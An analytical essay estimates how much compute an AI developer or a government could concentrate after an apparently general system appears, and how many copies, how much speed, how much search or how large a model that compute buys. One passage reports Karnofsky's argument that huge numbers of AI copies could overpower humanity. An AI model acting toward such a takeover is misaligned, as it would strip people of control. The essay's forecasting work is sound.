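The lower growth rate makes the shortage more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. In May 2026 it put demand at current prices between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000, and 500 million with inputs of 128,000. If supply grew for five months from those levels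 and demand matched the highest estimate, demand would exceed supply about two years after May 2026 if all requests were short, and after about ten months if they were of medium length. If they were all long, demand would already have exceeded supply in May 2026. Epoch calls these estimates highly uncertain, but they suggest that a shortage would affect software agents first, because they work with long inputs.

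A shortage of this kind can exist alongside a hardware overhang, because idle chips are scarce but more chips are in use than ever. A developer with a much more valuable system could reassign its own chips to that system and outbid other users for more. High prices make outbidding them more expensive, but *N* can still be very large if the system needs little hardware.

### One percent of the chips, or all of them

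OpenAI probably had the most compute of any frontier developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with compute use over the year split about evenly between research and serving customers.

If OpenAI had then found an apparently general system that needed 1% of those chips per copy, or about 17,400 H100e, it could have run 50 copies on its research chips without affecting service to customers, or 100 copies on all its chips. It could have done this suddenly, because reassigning chips requires no purchase or construction. Current models need far less than 1%. The eight chips that can run Reflection AI's Beam amount to roughly 20 H100e, so OpenAI's stock could have run about 87,000 copies of a model that size.

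Now suppose that one copy needed all 1.74 million H100e, perhaps because the system had to run an enormous number of attempts at each problem. OpenAI could have run one copy, but only by stopping its other research and cutting off its customers. If its stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time until it can run 100 copies is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, going from one copy to 100 would take 3.3 years, whereas in the 1% case all 100 could run on the first day. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, reaching 100 copies would take five years. The 1,000-fold claim, taken at face value, implies 7.2-fold growth a year, which would shorten the time to 2.3 years.

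That calculation unrealistically holds the software fixed. Newman reports that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. Chips become about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so better software would account for the remaining factor of about 7.7. If *h* fell by that factor each year while OpenAI's stock quadrupled, the company could run 100 copies after about 16 months. With no new chips, it would reach 100 copies in about 27 months. The forecast for a system that starts this large therefore depends more on software progress than on chip deliveries.

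## Estimating how much compute can be concentrated, and how soon

A developer with a promising new system can give it more of the company's own chips within days or weeks, rent chips in other companies' data centers within months, and get newly made chips from chip makers over years. By rough arithmetic, a company with OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could double the system's hardware within weeks. Its whole stock could grow two- or threefold within six months and at most about 20-fold within two years. Much of that later growth would have happened without any discovery, so a forecaster should also estimate how much the discovery adds.

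### Days to weeks: the developer's own chips

If the new system already runs on a share *s* of the developer's chips, giving it all the others multiplies its hardware by

$$M_{\text{weeks}} = \frac{1}{s}$$

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five large American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
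| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If the new system already had the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research, adding the rest would double its hardware, from about 870,000 H100e to 1.74 million. It may well start with less, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a system started on a tenth of the company's chips, its hardware could grow tenfold without OpenAI buying any more.

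A developer can concentrate only as much compute as it is willing to take from other work. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, each week without customers would cost almost $900 million, not counting later losses from customers who never came back. A company that believed it had general intelligence might accept that for a few weeks, but it couldn't do so for long, because customers help pay for the chips.

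Some of the chips that run a developer's models are also outside its control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and the chips it uses for this may equal about 25% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but can't reassign the chips.

DeepMind and Meta's lab can ask their parent companies for more compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice what its lab was using, but it uses many of those chips to select the posts and advertisements that bring in its revenue. Google had roughly 4 million H100e in operation and reserves just over half of its compute for its cloud business, which leaves about 2 million for everything else. DeepMind was probably already using most of that.

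Moving chips between teams inside a company can be quick, but it antagonizes the researchers who lose them. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google cut the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams in favor of another project. Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, soon left for OpenAI. A developer that takes compute from its other teams to scale up one system could lose people it needs to improve that system.

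These stock figures are a year old. Outside forecasts suggest that OpenAI's compute would roughly quadruple again in 2026, to around 7 million H100e. But the doubling depends only on how the developer divides its chips, not on how many it has.

### Months: other companies' chips

Let *O* be the developer's own stock, *W* the world's running stock, and *φ* the fraction of everyone else's chips that the developer can get. Its stock then grows by a factor of

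$$M_{\text{months}} = 1 + \varphi\,\frac{W-O}{O}$$

At the end of 2025, *W* was between 12 and 16 million H100e. At the higher figure, adding a tenth of everyone else's chips to OpenAI's 1.74 million would multiply its stock by 1.8. Adding a quarter would multiply it by 3, and adding all of them by 9. Because the increase depends so much on the share OpenAI could obtain, the useful evidence is about *φ*.

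Anyone trying to concentrate compute would have few owners to persuade. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies have their own uses for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists renting it to AI companies, running in-house AI labs, and improving products such as search and advertising, and says it is quite unclear which is largest.

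A willing owner of compute can supply it very quickly. 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese account of the 2026 scramble for chips, reports that Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May provided more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. That was a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had been using five months earlier.

Willing owners were hard to find. According to 量子位, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked Meta for compute, and Zuckerberg politely refused. Most other chips were committed under long contracts. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis found that the market for GPU rentals of less than three years barely functioned for most of 2026. AI labs and large cloud companies, which could raise money more easily than smaller buyers, had reserved almost all new chips for up to five years. Some cloud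 companies asked startups for multi-year commitments, up to 30% of the contract's value in advance, and even a guarantor.

By early December that market was active again. Buyers could reserve up to 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 50,000 H100e, for use from February 2027. A developer that wanted to double OpenAI's end-2025 stock would need 35 orders of that size.

Anthropic's spending is the best available evidence of how much a determined developer can scale compute in six months. Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which includes other infrastructure. If the extra $7 billion bought chips at first-quarter prices, Anthropic's compute rose 3.3-fold.

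It probably paid more than the old price. If the SpaceX deal's maximum of $15 billion a year had paid for the Colossus 1 data center alone, the rent would be

$$\frac{\$15\text{ billion}}{300{,}000 \times 8{,}760\text{ hours}} \approx \$5.70$$

per H100e per hour. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.35 that March. The deal also included part of a second site, so the true premium was smaller. If all the extra money had bought compute at 2.4 times the old price, Anthropic's stock would still have doubled. The largest plausible multiple for this time band is therefore two to three.

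OpenAI would find it harder to match that increase, because it started with more compute and would have to add more to double it. Its compute was already quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. A two- to threefold rise in the six months after a discovery would therefore leave it with 1 to 1.5 times as much compute as its usual growth would have.

A developer can also lose the chips it rents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's can end this way from early 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). SpaceX trains its own models, so if Anthropic demonstrated an apparently general system, SpaceX would have a strong reason to take the chips back and could do so within three months. SpaceX would lose a lot of money, since Anthropic provided almost a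 third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and is due to pay $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted chips are available. A developer planning a long scale-up should still check who can cancel its rental contracts, and when, before including rented chips in its compute estimate.

### Why extra money raises prices first

Over a few months, the number of chips in the world is nearly fixed. A richer buyer can only get more by leaving somebody else with fewer. Suppose that everyone else keeps spending the same amount of money on rentals, and that the developer accounts for a share *m* of total spending. If it multiplies its budget by *k*, total spending rises by a factor of 1 + *m*(*k* − 1). The same chips now cost that much more, so

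$$\text{price multiple} = 1 + m(k-1), \qquad \text{chip multiple} = \frac{k}{1+m(k-1)}$$

A developer with 11% of the market, about OpenAI's share of running compute, could spend ten times as much and get five times as many chips, with the price per chip doubling. This assumes that every chip is available to rent. Most are under contract, so the developer is bidding in a much smaller market, where it may be the largest buyer. If it already does half the spending there, spending ten times as much raises prices 5.5-fold and gets it only 1.8 times as many chips. A developer that starts with a share *m* of the market's spending can't get more than 1/*m* times its original number of chips, however much it spends.

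The assumption about other buyers is a simplification. Some will pay more to keep their chips, as a cloud company with its own lab might, so the developer will get even less compute for its money. Others will rent out spare chips if the price is high enough.

Rental prices in 2026 were consistent with this model. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. Clark and colleagues report that by October, venture capital firms were advertising their access to chips to attract startups, and a broker's chief technology officer was searching rural America for unused servers. High prices do bring out hidden hardware, but searches like this were very unlikely to find a million chips.

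Prices then fell. By late November, according to Parekh, an index of completed rentals had dropped 24% for Nvidia's B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the older H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at around $5 an hour. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes brokers who believed some startups had rented too much.

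There is little evidence that this is the start of a glut, though it could be. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. SemiAnalysis attributes November's fall in contract prices to new supply and the return of short leases, and sees no drop in demand. An Nvidia program with several cloud partners is bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly on leases of one to three years. A change in US export rules has left another 300 megawatts without tenants. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, these two sources add up to about 800,000 H100e. That would be useful to a developer that needs compute quickly, but it is less than half of what OpenAI had a year earlier.

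The fall in prices was also uneven. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said prices were dropping for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for tightly connected clusters. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk gains if people believe this, but it makes sense because large training runs need fast links between GPUs, while serving customer requests doesn't.

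A developer can rent cheap, scattered chips to serve its customers and move its own linked chips to training. SpaceX was trying to do this when Musk offered to rent GB300 chips to run the company's Grok models, so that all of the Colossus 2 data center not rented to others could go to training. He would consider only chips that were already switched on. With enough rentals, a developer could keep the research gains of the first few weeks without losing its customers.

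### Years: new supply

New chips take longer, but they soon outnumber the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so about 13 million were new that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock becomes

$$20 + 33 \approx 53 \text{ million at the end of 2026}, \qquad 53 + 83 \approx 137 \text{ million at the end of 2027}$$

These figures count chips sold, some of which will still be waiting for installation.

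The growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that chip makers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Shipments would therefore grow about 1.6-fold and then 1.4-fold, so the average chip would have to improve by more than half each year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold. This is close to the older pattern in the largest AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a sample covering 10–20% of existing capacity, found that the number of chips and the performance of each chip had both grown 1.6-fold a year.

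Sales may not stay on this path. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, though the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any revenue from its new Rubin chips as of the quarter that ended in July 2026.

A developer's stock grows with the world's stock and with its share of it:

$$M_{\text{years}} = \frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}} \times \frac{\text{new world stock}}{\text{old world stock}}$$

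OpenAI had about 9% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. If its share rose to 25% by the end of 2027, its compute would grow almost 20-fold. If its compute instead kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would grow 16-fold and OpenAI's share would reach 20%. OpenAI's own forecast is lower. It expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9. If that means 12 gigawatts and chips become more efficient at the recent rate, its compute would grow about 11-fold.

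Twenty-fold is a reasonable upper bound, because getting beyond it would mean taking chips from several companies as rich as OpenAI's own backers. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of running compute and grow a third faster than the world does. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, and from then on could grow only as fast as chip production.

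Production jumped sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when factories had spare capacity. AI chips now take nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a similar jump after an apparently general system appeared would require new factories.

It would also require an extraordinary amount of money. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which works out to about $30,000 for each of the 33 million H100e added. If additions grew sixfold in 2027 and each H100e became 1.3 times cheaper, the bill would be roughly

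$$33\text{ million} \times 6 \times \frac{\$30{,}000}{1.3} \approx \$4.6 \text{ trillion}$$

or about 14% of US GDP. Even Epoch AI's milder case, in which the leading developers keep growing fourfold a year after they run out of other people's chips, needs capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A believable demonstration of general intelligence might persuade investors that it will, but it would not by itself produce the income to repay them.

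Much of the coming compute supply already has a buyer. According to The Information, Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months. That equals about 13 years of spending at its late-2026 rate. A developer that discovers a general system after signing such contracts has a large advantage over one that still has to negotiate them.

A lack of buildings or power can delay the use of chips that a developer has already paid for. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, points to slow permits and shortages of equipment and labor. A 20-fold increase in OpenAI's compute would need about 21 gigawatts even after two years of efficiency gains, nearly twice the 12 gigawatts assumed above.

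The limit is tighter for a single linked site. The record for compute in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) expects that until the second half of 2027, no site will be much larger than Colossus 2, where SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e. Until then, a developer with more chips than that would have to split them between sites.

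### What a state could add

Governments have less need to bid for compute. The best-known proposal for a national project came from the commission that advises the US Congress on China. The top recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024).

The proposal was closer to a very large purchasing program than to the secret government laboratory its name suggests. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

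The commission also asked the Pentagon to give the project national priority, according to MeriTalk. This would take a "DX" rating, the higher of two ratings the US government can attach to an order. A supplier has to fill DX orders before its others, even if other customers offer to pay more. The government could therefore have its orders filled first without driving up prices as a company would.

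A rating doesn't create more chips, however, and it has no legal force over the Taiwanese company that makes most of them or the South Korean companies that make much of the memory. The American firms that design chips and run data centers would have to obey it, and their other customers would wait longer.

Taking over existing data centers would be faster. The five developers in Epoch AI's table together had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. The five largest owners had about 14 million, or 8 times OpenAI's stock, counting chips not yet installed. With one order, a government could therefore concentrate more compute than any developer could buy in six months, but this would shut down much of the country's cloud computing.

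The government's legal power to concentrate compute is uncertain. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which authorizes the priority ratings, also lets the president allocate services and facilities, and a broad reading might cover cloud computing. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, think the government could also use the Act to requisition power plants. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without congressional approval, and in 1953 Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse. Seizing data centers outright would probably require a new law, which would take at least months to pass and give the owners warning.

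Berg and Ho made the most detailed public estimate of how large an American project could get. They assumed it would pool private compute and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo program (0.8%) did at its peak, which is $122 billion to $244 billion a year. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and concluded that the project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough to perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate is a slightly smaller training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the trend.

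Some of these estimates are already out of date. If the sales trend held, the world had about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI, so pooling all US compute would give some 38 million, a year earlier than Berg and Ho's date. Private companies were also spending the equivalent of 3% of US GDP on AI, nearly four times Apollo's peak share. An Apollo-scale project would now be smaller than the industry it was meant to accelerate, and it would contribute mainly by pooling compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute and put it about a year ahead.

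Their power estimate is probably too low. They calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants newly planned for 2027 could supply. They assume a utilization of 0.4, apparently the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in training. A chip running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed still draws most of its rated power, so this factor shouldn't reduce the electricity needed. Without it, the estimate is 18.5 gigawatts.

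OpenAI's fleet supports the higher number. It had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e. At that ratio, 27 million H100e would need 29 gigawatts, or about 17 after two years of efficiency gains. Finding that much power in one place would be a serious obstacle. The project could largely avoid it by leaving the chips in data centers that already have power, but it would then have to train across many sites. In Epoch AI's database, 86 sites account for 44% of the world's AI compute.

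Berg and Ho also acknowledge that their estimate ignores how the project's own demand would raise prices. Priority orders would reduce this effect for American suppliers but not for foreign ones. Another problem they acknowledge is that a much larger training run needs a series of smaller test runs first, and more chips may not shorten that series by much. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort to train than expected.

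A war in Taiwan would be a bigger problem, because it is one of the likelier reasons for the US government to start a national project and could also cut off most of the supply of new chips. The project would then have to rely on pooling the chips already in the country.

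## Working out what the concentrated compute buys

A developer with more chips can run more copies of its system, run each copy faster, let the system work longer on each problem, or train a larger model. These uses share the same hardware, so a forecaster needs to know roughly how much of one the developer must give up to get more of another.

### More copies

The 2024 estimate that a training cluster could run a million or more copies of its own model rests on a short calculation. Suppose a developer has *n* chips, each chip can produce *q* tokens per second in total, and a copy must produce *v* tokens per second to be useful. The number of copies is

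$$N = \frac{nq}{v}$$

Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. With the 70-billion-parameter version, one H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second, spread over many requests. At 40 tokens per second for each copy,

$$N = \frac{24{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{40} = 1.2 \text{ million}$$

The number is so large because training involves far more text than any one copy will ever produce. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. A developer that trains a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens in *t* seconds needs hardware that performs 6*PD*/*t* operations per second. At the same speed, that hardware could generate 3*D*/*t* tokens per second, which gives

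$$N = \frac{3D}{tv}$$

The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model is harder to run, but its developer also needed a larger cluster to train it.

*Counting AGIs* reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Davidson assumed 3 × 10²⁵ training operations over 115 days, 10¹² operations per token, and ten tokens per second for each copy. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ training operations would lower the result to about 210,000 copies. Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each new generation, because developers would train on ten times as much data.

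Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had already made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky wrote that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If training takes *C* operations and a copy performs *c* operations per second, the total is

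$$\text{copy-years} = \frac{C}{c \times 31.5 \text{ million seconds}}$$

If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the compute used for training could run 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, even if none of them was smarter than a person. But a training run of that size would be over 2,000 times larger than Grok-3's, so the total is of little use for judging the systems of 2026.

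### Why memory sets a lower limit

All these estimates treat arithmetic speed as the limit. Critics of the million-copy figure replied that memory would run out first. Copies running on the same chips can share one set of parameters, but each copy also needs its own record of what it has read and written so far. Engineers call this the KV cache, and it grows with the length of the session. If a group of chips has memory *M*, the parameters take up *W*, and each copy's cache takes up *k*, then

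$$N_{\text{group}} = \frac{M - W}{k}$$

Eight of the chips that serve Reflection AI's Beam have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total, and the model's parameters take up 1,000. The remaining 1,300 gigabytes could hold the caches of 1,300 copies at one gigabyte each, but only 65 copies at 20 gigabytes each. One critic thought that a model the size of a human brain might need a cache of 1,000 gigabytes, in which case each copy's cache would fill three or four of these chips.

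Long sessions cause this problem in practice. According to SemiAnalysis, they strain the chips' high-bandwidth memory, and operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage. That can work well. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which eight Nvidia B300 chips ran 512 coding sessions at once with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. With a shared storage system attached, the chips produced 3.7 times as much output per hour as with their own memory alone. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA, which helped run the test, sells storage and so had an interest in the result.

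Newer measures of inference performance take memory into account. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares chips by their speed, their memory and the connections between them. Nexithon Technologies reports that by this measure an Nvidia GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its rated speed is only 2.5 times as high. Linking the chips in groups of 72 instead of eight nearly doubles what each can do. Fast links therefore help even when the chips run separate copies of a system that don't need to communicate.

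Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures the number of copies more directly. Its AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents to find the most agents a system can run at once while meeting its speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. The result depends heavily on the supplier. At a target of 20 tokens per second, Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's system and 3,551 for one built with AMD chips. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself, so AMD's engineers might be able to close some of the gap.

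These figures make it possible to redo the sum for a developer in 2026. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's stock at around 7 million H100e by the end of the year, up from 1.74 million. Suppose the older chips are all H200s, which count as one H100e each, and the newer ones are all GB300s, which count as 2.5. OpenAI would then have 2.1 million GB300s, and

$$N = 2.1\text{ million} \times 57.5 + 1.74\text{ million} \times 1.4 \approx 123 \text{ million}$$

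The older chips make up a quarter of the total H100e but run only 2% of the agents. An estimate of the number of agents based on H100e could therefore be off by more than a factor of ten.

An agent using one of today's most capable models needs roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They calculated that those chips could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents. If the chips ran today's most capable models instead, agents running nonstop would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a full-time job, so that is 33 million to 167 million agents.

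WEKA's test ran 64 DeepSeek sessions per chip, so AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 is probably fair for a model of that kind. Dividing 123 million by 11 to 57 gives about 2 million to 11 million copies of a frontier model for OpenAI, or half as many if it used only the half of its compute that goes to research. The million-copy estimate was about right for a leading developer, but the critics were right that it put too many copies on each chip. The 2024 calculation had 50 copies per H100, while these figures give only one to five frontier copies per GB300.

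### Copies and workers

A copy may do much less work than a human, or much more. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. An apparently general system might meet that standard and still be slow. Forethought considers a system that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

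One advantage copies have over staff is that a developer can improve all of them by training one and sending its new parameters to the rest. But identical copies share blind spots, so a million of them may fail on a problem for the same reason.

There may not be enough paid work for all the copies either. Li and Bye calculate that for even 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices, AI companies would have to earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A developer with spare copies would probably assign many of them to research.

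### Faster copies

Extra copies don't help with work that has to be done in sequence. To finish it sooner, a developer has to make each copy faster, which uses a lot of capacity.

Nexithon Technologies reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 for each request. With five requests at once, each ran five times faster, at 161 tokens per second, but total output fell by 98%, to 804 tokens per second.

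Those settings are near the two ends of the range, and a developer could choose one in between, but it would still be hard to run many copies at high speed. Dario Amodei predicted in 2024 that a training cluster could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a person thinks at about ten tokens per second, as Davidson assumed, 161 tokens per second is about 16 times human speed. At five copies per 72-chip rack, a million copies running that fast would need 14.4 million chips, several times what OpenAI has. A developer is more likely to speed up a few copies that are holding up the rest, such as one that plans a project or decides which experiment to run next.

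### Longer work on each problem

Extra compute can also go into trying the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 give 99%. This only helps if somebody can tell which attempt worked, so it suits proofs and well-tested programs better than business strategies. Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than these figures imply.

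In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 mathematics problems at once, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9% of the total. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

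A success rate of 9% is impressive for research problems that mathematicians had not solved. Because OpenAI's total includes the failures, it is a better guide to what another large run might achieve than a single famous proof is. But more than half of the papers had no machine-checkable proof, so human experts would have to read them. A developer that ran ten times as many problems would need ten times as much expert checking.

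Anthropic's attack on HAWK is an example of long work on a single problem. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

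That cost is about $1,700 an hour. At March's price of $2.35 per H100-hour, a developer could rent about 700 H100s for that amount. This is probably more than the work needed, because usage prices normally include a profit. A developer with 7 million H100e could therefore run at least 10,000 projects of this size at once, but it would soon run short of suitable problems, and perhaps of researchers to guide the work. The success rate on problems like this is also unknown, since companies rarely publish their models' failures.

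Rising token use has offset much of the saving from cheaper tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index that adjusts for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, so prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased their token use faster than token prices fell.

Zhu's result also casts doubt on the tenfold annual fall in cost that Newman reported. Chips become about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so for costs to fall tenfold, better software must cut the hardware each copy needs by a factor of about 7.7. If OpenAI's compute also quadruples each year, it can go from one copy of a very demanding system to 100 in about 16 months. If costs only halve each year, software contributes a factor of about 1.5, and the wait is about 30 months. The true wait could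 be shorter, because a shortage of chips can keep prices up while costs fall. Zhu's index also depends on the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by 0.49 log points.

### Larger training runs

Training a larger model takes longer to produce benefits. *Counting AGIs* gives 100 days as a common length for a frontier training run and notes that none has lasted more than 180 days. Developers avoid longer runs because their hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

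Suppose OpenAI used 3.5 million H100e, half of its projected stock, for 100 days. If the chips reached 21% of their peak speed, as Reflection AI's did in steady running, the run would perform

$$3.5 \times 10^6 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \times 0.21 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{28}$$

operations. That is 27 times what Grok-3 took. A forecast in *Counting AGIs*, based on Epoch AI's code, has the largest training runs reaching about this size in 2028. If OpenAI had to keep the run in one data center with 1.4 million H100e, it could manage 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 11 times Grok-3's total.

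Translating those operations into ability is difficult because developers can predict a larger model's error fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do. On the curve that they fit to small models, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to training compute *C* raised to the power *b*. If *b* were −0.05, a run 27 times larger would reduce that part by 15%. Small reductions in error can come with large gains in ability. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but Forethought points out that it could translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

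The larger model would also take more compute to run. Under the usual rule that parameters and training data should grow in proportion, 27 times the training compute means about five times the parameters, so the same chips could run only about a fifth as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected better methods to make up for this, noting that in 2024 GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. But that comparison covers four years, and a developer in a race would have to decide within weeks whether to give up copies for a better model.

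### Whether the copies speed up AI research

If a system can do AI research, its developer can use copies of it to improve the system's software. The improved software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which then do more research. Whether this software feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Forethought uses an example to show how software progress can speed up or slow down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

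The parameter *r* measures this. It is the number of times that software output doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If *r* is 1, each new doubling of output takes twice as much research as the last. There are also twice as many researchers by then, so it takes the same amount of time. In general, each doubling takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. When *r* is above 1 this number is less than 1, so the doublings come faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the first five, which make the software 32 times better, take the following times.

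| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Days for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 |
| 1 | 1 | 150 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 105 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 73 |

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months. It guesses that full automation of AI research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The times in the table are based on one month, so they would be twice as long if each doubling took two.

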